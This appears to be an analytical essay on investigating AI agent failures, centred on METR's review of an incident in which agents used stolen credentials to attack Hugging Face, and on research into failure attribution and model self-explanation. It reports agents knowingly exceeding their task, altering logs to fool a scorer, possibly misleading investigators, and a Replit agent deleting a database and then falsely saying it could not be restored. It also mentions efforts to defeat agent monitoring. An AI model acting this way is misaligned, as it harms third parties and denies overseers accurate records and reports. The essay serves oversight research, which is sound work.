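The three investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators call them often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but expect that they missed other errors.

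METR's investigators were also concerned that the AIs helping them were biased in the agents' favour. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless description. The AI that summarised this did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. But METR says it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

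The more serious limitation was that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could change a suspected cause and see whether the model would still attack, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with Mythos 5, so METR had to base all its conclusions about this model's motives on the logs.

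OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says that, apart from these passages and the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

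### How the recorded motive changed

According to early accounts, the agents wanted the answers to the test. OpenAI first reported that its models had inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and had looked for secret information to help them cheat. Fortune (2026) also wrote that they were looking for answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR, however, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

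This makes sense given the agents' position. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators did not plan this, but they estimate that around 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Within hours of finding the message board, agents had worked out what the hidden data should be without completing the task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the data in the wrong way, so they needed to know how to get their answer accepted. In fact, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting what they had.

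METR's figures on motive are weaker evidence. Its AI analysts labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, and could give an agent several labels. They labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 were given both labels. When the analysts had to pick one main motive, they picked the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want to read an earlier transcript either to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

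The early accounts were therefore more incomplete than wrong. A good cause record would list both motives, rank the scorer as more important, and assign moderate confidence to that ranking.

The ranking affects which repair would help most. If agents are trying to find solutions, a developer can store the solutions somewhere safer. That would help much less with agents that already have an answer and are trying to get it past a check. For those agents, it would probably help more to remove the impossible tasks or give agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible. None of these repairs addresses why the agents were willing to attack another company.

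In the transcripts, METR also found that agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts a more reassuring suggestion in Fortune's early coverage, that the models did not know they were hacking and may not have thought of their work as cheating. Fortune drew on a Hugging Face report that reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, but actions alone are poor evidence of what an agent recognised.

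If that reasoning is faithful, the agent knowingly committed a violation. METR looked for this kind of recognition in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it cannot say how common it was among the 700. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The origin of the behaviour is harder to assess from outside. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. The investigators could not pursue this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's technical report dates the behaviour to more than two months before the break-in and describes it as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

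### Logs that an agent can change

Agents had altered parts of the log in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. All the alterations it found were small tests and easy to spot. METR cannot rule out better-hidden ones, although it would have expected to find some intermediate cases if agents had learned to hide their changes well. The agents reasoned about fooling the scorer and very little about hiding from people, but their changes can still mislead an investigator who relies on the same log. An unnoticed false entry is worse than a missing one, because the investigator will treat it as evidence.

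Developers should therefore write logs to a separate system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones, and for which the agent has no credentials. A second record that somebody else controls, such as the logs of the service the agent was using, also helps because an investigator can compare the two. A backup that the agent can reach is much less useful. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by then agents had obtained administrator access to the system it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but could not be certain.

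In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. Later that month, it described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

The investigation raised fewer doubts about the chain of thought than about the record of actions. METR searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning text to fool the scorer, and found no evidence of any. METR is not sure why, but the models may have learned that graders do not look at their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. If so, that is a good reason to continue the policy. Reasoning that an agent has not manipulated can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the agent reached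 its decisions.

### Who investigates, and with what access

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes the proposal, AI companies should systematically log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers should lead or at least review these investigations, which should establish what the agents did, what motivated them and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigations should also trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address it.

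The Hugging Face investigation had much of the access that the proposal asks for, but little of what would be needed to find the origin:

| Access METR wants | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | A bit over 90% of the relevant activity |
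| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Remove parts of the training data and study the effect (for more thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind. It produced a much better account of the trigger than the public had before, and some evidence about the computation. The public still depends on OpenAI for information about the origin.

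METR was also due to investigate Anthropic's incidents, under a plan announced in September 2026. METR's list of posts, which runs to 5 November, includes reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report but no investigation of the incidents. This is only weak evidence that none has been published, because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation.

Such investigations happen only if a company agrees to them, and the company can set their scope. Regulators could require more. Ezell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose AI to report serious incidents. The third draft of the accompanying code of practice, which may differ from the final version, called for a root cause analysis but did not specify how to carry it out or what information to use. It called for the chain of events only "as far as it is reconstructable".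 A developer that deletes its logs after a month can truthfully say it cannot reconstruct much, so a duty to analyse causes achieves little unless developers must also keep the evidence.

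## How accurately do people and language models assign causes from a log?

A complete trajectory is only useful if someone can identify the cause of a failure from it. METR's investigators had no time to carefully check the motives their AI analysts assigned. Several research groups have measured how well people and language models identify causes from trajectories. People who follow the same written rules usually agree on the type of error. Language models choose the same type as people much less often, and in long trajectories they usually miss the step that people consider decisive.

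### From the trajectory to a cause code

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, had people code 170 failed trajectories in two passes. On the first pass, coders read from the beginning and marked every error, with its step number, a short description and the reason it counted as an error. On the second, they looked for the earliest error from which the agent did not recover and chose the cause code based on that step alone.

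Five of the nine codes describe something the agent did: it ignored its instructions or plan, invented information, made an invalid tool call, misread a tool's output, or misunderstood what the user wanted. The other four cover information the user didn't provide, requests that no available tool can meet, blocks by safety or access restrictions, and system faults such as an unreachable server. A checklist of yes/no questions settles borderline cases.

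Marking every error first keeps the coder from settling on an early error that the agent later corrected. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that handles web and file tasks, the coders marked 295 errors, nearly seven per run.

The last error is an even worse choice, because it is usually a symptom of an earlier one. In one Magentic-One run, the planning agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked a request, and the agent gave an unsupported final answer. The correct label for the cause is invented information, but Barke and colleagues' automatic judge chose the filter. A company that relied on this judgment might relax its filter, but the agent would still not have the PDF.

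This happens because an agent bases each step on the steps before it. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction at the first step but shows no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in an endless loop. The original error often looks reasonable when the agent makes it, while its consequences come with error messages and repeated attempts. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. A method that scores each step separately tends to pick the final failed retry as the cause instead of the wrong tool argument that led to it.

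People took an average of 20 to 24 minutes to code each trajectory, or 62.5 hours for the full set. A single language-model judge cost about five cents per trajectory, and one version of Barke and colleagues' full system cost 18 cents. Companies with thousands of failures will therefore want to use models even if the models are much less accurate than people.

### What agreement between coders shows

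The usual way to check a coding scheme is to have two people code the same failures independently. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading, since two coders who both use one code most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders assign one of two codes to each of 100 failures. They agree on 84, and each uses the more common code 80 times. If they had assigned codes at random at those rates, both would have chosen the more common code in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and the other code in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, which here is only (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

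The coders also agreed less often on the rarer code than the 84% suggests. These numbers are only possible if both coders chose the more common code 72 times, both chose the rarer one 12 times, and they disagreed on the other 16. Each used the rarer code 20 times, so when one coder assigned it, the other agreed only 60% of the time. If the rarer code is "knowing violation", a company should worry about the 60% rather than the 84%.

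Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 for their nine codes, with values from 0.87 to 0.93 for the three pairs of coders. This agreement is very high, but it comes from only 30 trajectories. If coders use each code about as often as in the full set, one more disagreement between two of them lowers their kappa by about 0.04. The 30 trajectories also came from the three sources used to develop the codes. The team later coded 45 trajectories from other researchers' collections, but did not include them in the agreement test. I expect a different team with different agents would agree somewhat less.

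A high kappa shows that different people can apply the codes in the same way, but the codes may still be wrong, because coders who read the same log under the same rules will miss the same things. Even if every coder had agreed, from the chains of thought in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, that the models believed their targets were simulated, their agreement would not have added support for that claim. It takes an experiment to show whether a code identifies the real cause.

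### How often language models match the human label

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, writes checks for a language-model judge based on the tool descriptions, any company policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that there are 11 T-shirt options, one check recounts the options in the tool's reply. The judge then reads the trajectory along with a list of failed checks, and names the critical step and a cause code. The table compares AgentRx with a judge that works without these checks.

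| Source of trajectories | Median steps | Correct step, plain judge → AgentRx | Correct code, plain judge → AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 36 | 29.9% → 42.7% | 30.8% → 47.0% |
| Flash (cloud service incidents) | 3 | 80.2% → 82.5% | 58.7% → 65.9% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 33 | 32.6% → 36.4% | 35.6% → 46.2% |
| Other researchers' collections | 10 | 51.9% → 61.5% | 46.7% → 59.3% |

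The paper's headline results are relative improvements of 75% in finding the step, compared with an earlier method, and 30% in choosing the code, compared with the plain judge. The 30% amounts to about 12 percentage points, and on τ-bench AgentRx still gets the code wrong more than half the time. The figures also slightly overstate the gains, because Barke and colleagues tried several versions and report the best one for each measure. The version that was best at finding the step on Flash did not use the failed checks at all.

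The judge's accuracy also varies widely between codes. On τ-bench, human coders attributed 13 of the 39 failures to missing information from the user, the most common cause. In the two versions for which Barke and colleagues break down the results by code, the judge got none of these right. When it had the failed checks, it was right every time about misread tool outputs. A company that charted this judge's codes would probably work on how the agent reads tool outputs, and might never learn that the agent should ask customers more questions. Coding more failures would not help, because the judge would keep making the same mistake. A later section discusses how to correct the counts.

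### Results on Who&When

The most widely used test of this kind is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labeled with the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten turns, software assembled the team for each task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and average 52 turns.

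The responsible agent is much easier to identify than the responsible step. On 44 of the Magentic-One runs, which Barke and colleagues relabelled using their own definition, AgentRx named the right agent 71% of the time but the right step only 36%. The gap makes sense because a run has only a handful of agents but dozens of steps. An engineer who knows only the agent still knows whose prompt and tools to inspect.

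In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their method of the same name on Who&When and reran older methods for comparison. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues did the same with their method, SOAP. Bi and colleagues tested AgentScope, the software that collects candidate failures before selecting one. The table shows how often each method found the labelled step.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | Reported by |
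|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 14.8% | 6.9% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | Jin and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
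| AgentScope | 25.4–77.8% | 22.4–34.5% | Bi and colleagues |

The 77.8% is the top of a very wide range, and on long runs AgentScope's best result is the same as SOAP's. The tests also differ. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues held back half of the runs for testing, which leaves about 29 long ones, so a single run changes the score by more than three points. These figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking the best methods. By all of them, even the best methods find the labelled step in long runs only about a third of the time.

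These methods are more useful for producing a shortlist. On 85 runs from TraceElephant, another benchmark, ReCast's first choice matched the labelled step 36% of the time, but its top five choices included that step 78% of the time. An engineer can read five suggested steps much faster than the whole run.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be problems with the labels. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the labelled error was a failure that the agents recovered from by passing the job from the web-browsing agent to the file-reading agent. The run only became unrecoverable later, when an agent made up a file path. Bi and colleagues similarly object that the labels typically mark the first potential mistake, even though capable agents often repair such mistakes. It is unclear how many labels have this problem, but a reader who identified the true cause every time would probably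 score less than 100%.

### Longer logs and faults outside the agent

Most of these runs are short compared with what agents now produce. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the main difficulty in long logs is finding the evidence, because judges settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough. They gave judges tools to search the log and had them make a diagnosis. They then continued each session in two ways. In one, they repeatedly asked the judge to reconsider its answer. In the other, called Continual Search, they asked it to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet read.

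One of their tests was TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues that contains 148 trajectories with a median length of 100,000 tokens. The judge has to find both the location and the category of errors. Strong models did poorly on the measure that requires both to be right. GPT-5.5 scored 14% at first, 17% after reconsidering and 21% after Continual Search. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13%, 14% and 15% at the same stages. Over the four turns of Continual Search, the evidence Opus had read grew from about 20,000 to 24,000 tokens, still only about a quarter of a typical log.

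Raj and colleagues also built a harder test, MegaRCA-Mix, from 50 human-labelled failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens. They score judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge gives wrong labels or misses correct ones. Opus improved from 0.47 to 0.61 with Continual Search but only to 0.48 when asked to reconsider, which supports their argument. But GPT-5.5 improved from 0.36 to 0.57 with either method. On a third benchmark, with 33 trajectories, each model got two more answers correct with Continual Search.

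On short logs, extra turns often made the judges less accurate. They had already seen most of the evidence, and when pressed to reconsider, they often switched to a wrong answer. A company should therefore ask a judge to keep searching only when much of the log is still unread.

MegaRCA-Mix also allows a judge to blame the harness, the environment or the grader (the program that marks the agent's work) instead of the model. Suppose a grader rejects a correct answer because it expects a different date format. The agent made no error, but a judge that has to name one will probably find something, such as a clumsy search at step 6. The company would then train the model to search better while the grader went on rejecting correct answers. To avoid this, the judge needs access to the grader's output and the test configuration, as well as permission to blame them, and MegaRCA-Mix provides both.

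### When language models write the labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to produce them. To train ReCast, Jin and colleagues collected 1,496 failed runs and asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to name the decisive step in each. All three models agreed on 766 runs, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People reviewed the remaining 384, about a quarter of the total.

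This is a sensible way to save human time if the judges make different mistakes. When they share a mistake, they can agree unanimously on the wrong answer, and the manual review will not catch it because it covers only the runs without a majority. Shared mistakes are quite likely because the judges read the same log with the same kind of prompt, and a conspicuous error message near the end may mislead all of them.

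Jin and colleagues' own figures suggest that some of the judges' agreement comes from shared mistakes. If the judges' mistakes were independent and rarely fell on the same wrong step, each judge would have to be right about 80% of the time for the votes to be unanimous in 51% of runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Yet when Jin and colleagues had three other models read whole logs at once on TraceElephant, whose runs come from the same two agent systems, the models matched the labels at most 15% of the time. The judges that made the training labels may well be better than those models, and some unanimous votes may have had fewer than three answers because only valid answers count, but the gap between 80% and 15% is large.

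The labels are still useful. After training on them, ReCast matched 36% and 27% of the labels on the two parts of TraceElephant, more than any other method that Jin and colleagues tested. People could improve the labels by also checking a random sample of the unanimous cases, which would show how often the judges are all wrong together. Using judges from a different developer than the agent's would also help, given METR's worry that AI analysts were too lenient towards agents built on the same model.

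Another way to get labels is to plant the error, so that its location is known. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, inserts a mistake into successful runs and keeps only the runs that then fail. GPT-5.6 Luna found 64% of these planted errors, compared with 32% of the labelled errors in the short Who&When runs. Part of the difference is that the planted runs are shorter, which raises the accuracy of random guessing from 16% to 26%. Planted mistakes may also be easier to spot than natural ones, which were at least plausible enough for the agent to produce. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a company's real failures.

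### Learning from failures without step labels

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to avoid step labels. Their method, SOAP, starts with a collection of runs known only to have failed. A language model reads each step, and SOAP records the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers. Since most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, the patterns that recur across the collection mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives high suspicion scores to steps that fit them poorly.

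To deal with downstream contamination, SOAP then passes some of the suspicion backwards. It uses the model's attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier step when it processes a later one:

final score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

Later steps that draw heavily on the step in question get larger weights, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion SOAP passes back. In one run, the final turn initially scored highest, although it only repeated a wrong answer. After the correction, a step four turns earlier scored highest, where an agent had misread a program's structure.

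The backward step raised accuracy on the short Who&When runs from 39% to 48%. It added only about one percentage point on the long runs and less than half a point on a larger benchmark of 2,226 trajectories.

SOAP also needs more labels than its description suggests. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on 20% of the runs to choose its settings, including which patterns to compare steps with. Before the backward correction, accuracy on the short runs was 39% with the selected patterns and 12% with all of them. A company could probably use SOAP with a few dozen labelled failures instead of thousands, but it would need some. SOAP only points to a step, so a coder still has to work out what went wrong there.

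### Confirmed errors and inferred causes

Coders often know for certain that an output is wrong but can only guess why the agent produced it. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks from real professional work by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), illustrates this difference. Scripts do most of the marking by comparing the agent's files with an expert's. If an agent designs a path that would make a cutting tool hit the workpiece, a script can confirm the collision.

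Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. About three-quarters fell under "understanding" or "approach". They conclude that the main bottleneck is professional knowledge, not the ability to carry out the work. They point out that agents often write improvised scripts instead of using the specialist software an expert would choose.

This is plausible, but the scripts also fit other explanations. Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, and Sun and colleagues had to add graphical controls to agents originally built for the command line. An agent might know which program an expert would open but avoid it because it is bad at clicking through menus. That agent would need more practice with graphical software, whereas better professional knowledge would help one that didn't know which program to use. A cause record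 should therefore list the failed check under the event and the suspected lack of knowledge, with lower confidence, under the causes.

### Does every failure have a decisive step?

Nearly all of this work assumes that each failed run has one decisive step, but researchers define that step differently. Raj and colleagues look for the first departure from a correct run, Barke and colleagues for the first error without a recovery, and Bi and colleagues for the error that best explains the outcome. Jin and colleagues use the definition in Who&When, where a step is decisive if correcting its action and continuing the run from there would turn failure into success. The root cause is the earliest such step.

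That definition is close to the meaning of "cause" in experimental work, but it can leave a failure with no decisive step. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong date because of an error at step 5, and in the wrong city because of an unrelated error at step 9. If someone corrects only the date, the agent may still choose the wrong city, and correcting only the city leaves the date wrong. In that case neither step is decisive, although both errors need fixing.

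The definition can also pick out a step that contains no error. If the agent had begun by writing itself a note to check every detail before booking, it might have caught both mistakes. Step 1 could therefore count as decisive unless a rule limits which corrections are allowed. Agents also behave partly at random, so the same correction might lead to success in only six runs out of ten. Most labels for natural failures come from people or models who judge what would have happened after a correction, without rerunning the agent.

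Naming a decisive step is also misleading when the problem lies outside the agent. Jin and colleagues consider only the agents' own actions as candidates, and left out two Who&When runs because the labelled error was in a tool's output. Such cases may be common elsewhere. In Barke and colleagues' data, the codes for missing information, unsupported requests, blocked access and system faults account for 41% of failures on τ-bench, 33% on Flash and 30% on Magentic-One, but only 4% in the other collections. The critical step in these runs may show only where the agent ran into the problem. Many tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym test could not be solved in the intended way, and correcting a single step would not have changed that.

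The decisive step is still a useful convention because it gives an engineer a place to start reading. But the form should let a coder list several independent errors, or record that no step by the agent was decisive. When three judges name three different steps, the run may be hard to read, or it may have no single right answer. Such disagreement may have occurred in many of the 384 runs that Jin and colleagues sent for manual review. If a reviewer has to choose one step anyway, the label will look as certain as a unanimous one.

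## What happens when a model is asked why it failed?

When three judges name three different steps, an engineer may ask the agent itself. The answer is easy to get and usually sounds sensible. The agent that deleted its monitoring code might reply that the module was slowing down requests, and the engineer could copy that into the cause record. How far the engineer can trust the reply depends largely on what information the agent had when it wrote it and on how the engineer asked the question.

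### Five ways to collect a reason

| Method | What the model has in front of it | What it could be drawing on | How the request can supply the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text during the run | The task and the log so far | The processing that leads to the next action | Only a little, unless the prompt lists things to consider |
| A reason demanded before each action | The same, plus the demand | A plan, or a justification for what it was about to do anyway | A box marked "safety reasons" will get safety reasons |
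| A question later in the same conversation | The transcript, the outcome and the question | The transcript, internal activity from the run, and general knowledge of why such things happen | "Why did you panic?" |
| The same question to a fresh copy given the log | The log and the question | The log and general knowledge | "Why did this agent hide its changes?" |
| A structured report the model is trained to write | The transcript and a fixed set of headings | The same as for a later question, plus habits learned in training | A cause with no heading may go unreported |

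The advantage of the reasoning text is that the model reads it before acting. If the agent writes that the monitor is slow and should be deleted, those words become part of the input that produces the delete command. But the model may have been going to delete the monitor anyway and written a reason to justify it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes both reasoning that matched the model's internal activity and reasoning that seemed to be made up. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one.

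Requiring an agent to give a reason before every action produces a complete set of reasons, but it may also change what the agent does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that asking a model to explain its answers can make them less accurate. The requirement could also help, since an agent that has to justify a deletion might notice that the module is a safeguard and leave it alone. Either way, if a company adds the requirement after a failure, the agent it then studies may behave differently from the one that failed.

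After the run, the model has the transcript but no separate memory to consult. Some products also remove the reasoning text from earlier turns before the model answers the next one. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model explaining itself in the same conversation can draw on its internal activity from the original task, including reasoning that it never put into words. Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs is therefore probably too strong.

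The model doesn't have to use that activity, though, and even a correct report of it could miss the cause. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz made this point in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* about decoders, programs that translate a network's internal state into something people can read. A decoder can show that information was present, but not that the network used it. Similarly, an agent might truthfully report that it knew the file was a safeguard, even though this knowledge didn't affect the deletion.

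If the engineer replays the exact conversation to a fresh copy of the same model, including the reasoning text, the copy will reproduce practically the same internal activity as the original. If the engineer instead pastes the log into a new conversation as a document about some other agent, the copy is in much the same position as any other coder.

### The question can supply the answer

"Why did you disable oversight?" presupposes that the agent's action counts as disabling oversight, and a cooperative agent will probably accept that description and explain it. "Why did you delete this file at step 30?" presupposes less about what the action meant. Even from the neutral version, the agent can infer that something went wrong, because people seldom ask for reasons when everything has gone well.

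Information in the question can make an explanation look far more insightful than it is. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to their authors, aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. DeepSeek V4 did worst, matching only 23% of the answers to the right author in the basic version of the task, where guessing would give 33%. Its average stated confidence was 88%.

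After most of the sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4 now mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. It may well have been right, since its errors went in the direction that a stereotype about formal writing would predict. But the conversation now contained both its guesses and the correct ages, and anyone comparing them could have made the same diagnosis. The explanations are therefore little evidence that the model could observe its own bias. The study also used only three texts and counted mentions by searching for a word stem. Such an admission doesn't change the model used in the next conversation, although a user may feel that the model has learned something.

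The layout of the reply can also affect whether a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small language models on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target, and measured how often the models admitted failed attempts. In one test, they restarted the model at the point where it could begin a report. Inserting a paragraph break, which had come before such reports in training, made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the answer wrong made them no more consistent. Supplying the first few words of a report had a larger effect than the paragraph break.

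An engineer can reduce these problems by asking what the agent noticed before asking why it acted, and by putting the same question to several copies of the conversation, since the replies will vary. The engineer can also ask one copy to explain something the agent never did. If the copy gives an equally fluent reason for that, its reason for the real deletion deserves little weight.

### How a model added 36 and 59

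Researchers can rarely compare a model's explanation with what happened inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did so for a simple sum in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

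To find out what the model had computed, the researchers built a second network that imitates parts of the first but is easier to read. Its units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They then traced which features led to the answer, and found two routes running side by side:

- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
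- An exact route combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither route involves carrying a 1. The model's explanation was partly true, because it did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the researchers found no sign of the rest of the procedure it described. They also traced the sum in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to the school method there.

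Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many of people's explanations of sums, which describe carrying, and the model learned to produce similar ones. Nobody showed it how to do the calculation internally. Training adjusted its internal connections until its answers were right, so its method didn't have to resemble anything people write down.

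The readable network is an imperfect copy of the original model, and the researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But experiments on the original model do support their account of the exact route. Claude also uses the feature for 6 + 9 to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, adding 36 to 1959 to get the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models and propose that these represent numbers as points on a spiral and add by manipulating the spirals. If they are right, an explanation based on carrying the 1 would be wrong for those models too.

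Agent failures also have stock explanations, such as misreading the instructions or trying to be efficient. A stock explanation is weak evidence because the model would often write it whatever the cause was. Suppose the agent blames slow requests in 90% of the runs where speed was the reason for the deletion, and in 80% of the runs where it wasn't. An engineer who initially saw a 50% chance that speed was the reason should then raise that estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%.

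### What people report about their own choices

People also give stock reasons for behaviour that had other causes. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

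A shopper who said the chosen pair was better made must have been wrong, because the pairs were identical. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their behaviour often infer a likely cause from shared beliefs about why people do things, then mistake this inference for a memory. They supported this by showing that outsiders who knew only the situation often gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it.

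In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud during a task can accurately report what they are attending to, and that doing so mostly slows them down without changing how they solve the problem. Reports made soon after the task can also be accurate, although people forget things and fill the gaps. Asking for reasons is less reliable because people then infer causes they never attended to, and asking during the task can change how they do it. On this view, the shoppers had not attended to position, so they had no memory of it to report.

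This fits the advice to prefer reasoning text from the run and to ask what the agent noticed before asking why it acted. But forgetting is much less of a problem for a model, which can reread an exact transcript a month later. A model's reasoning text also feeds into its next action, while a person who thinks aloud would mostly have had the same thoughts in silence. And a model that has learned from human explanations may repeat the mistakes people make about themselves, but arrive at them differently. The study of shoppers is a good reason to doubt fluent explanations, but it can't show how often a particular model's explanations are wrong.

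### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no changes. When he asked about it, the agent wrote that it had panicked when the database appeared to be empty. It also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked.

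The agent's account of the damage was therefore false, and a user who believed it might have given up on data he could recover in minutes. The rollback did not test the other claim. A person might blame panic after such an accident, but it is hard to say what panic would mean for a language model. The apparently empty database is the useful part of the explanation, because an engineer could test it by rerunning the agent with a database that visibly contained data. A cause record should leave out the panic and list the empty result as a possible trigger, with low confidence until someone runs that test.

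### Training a model to confess

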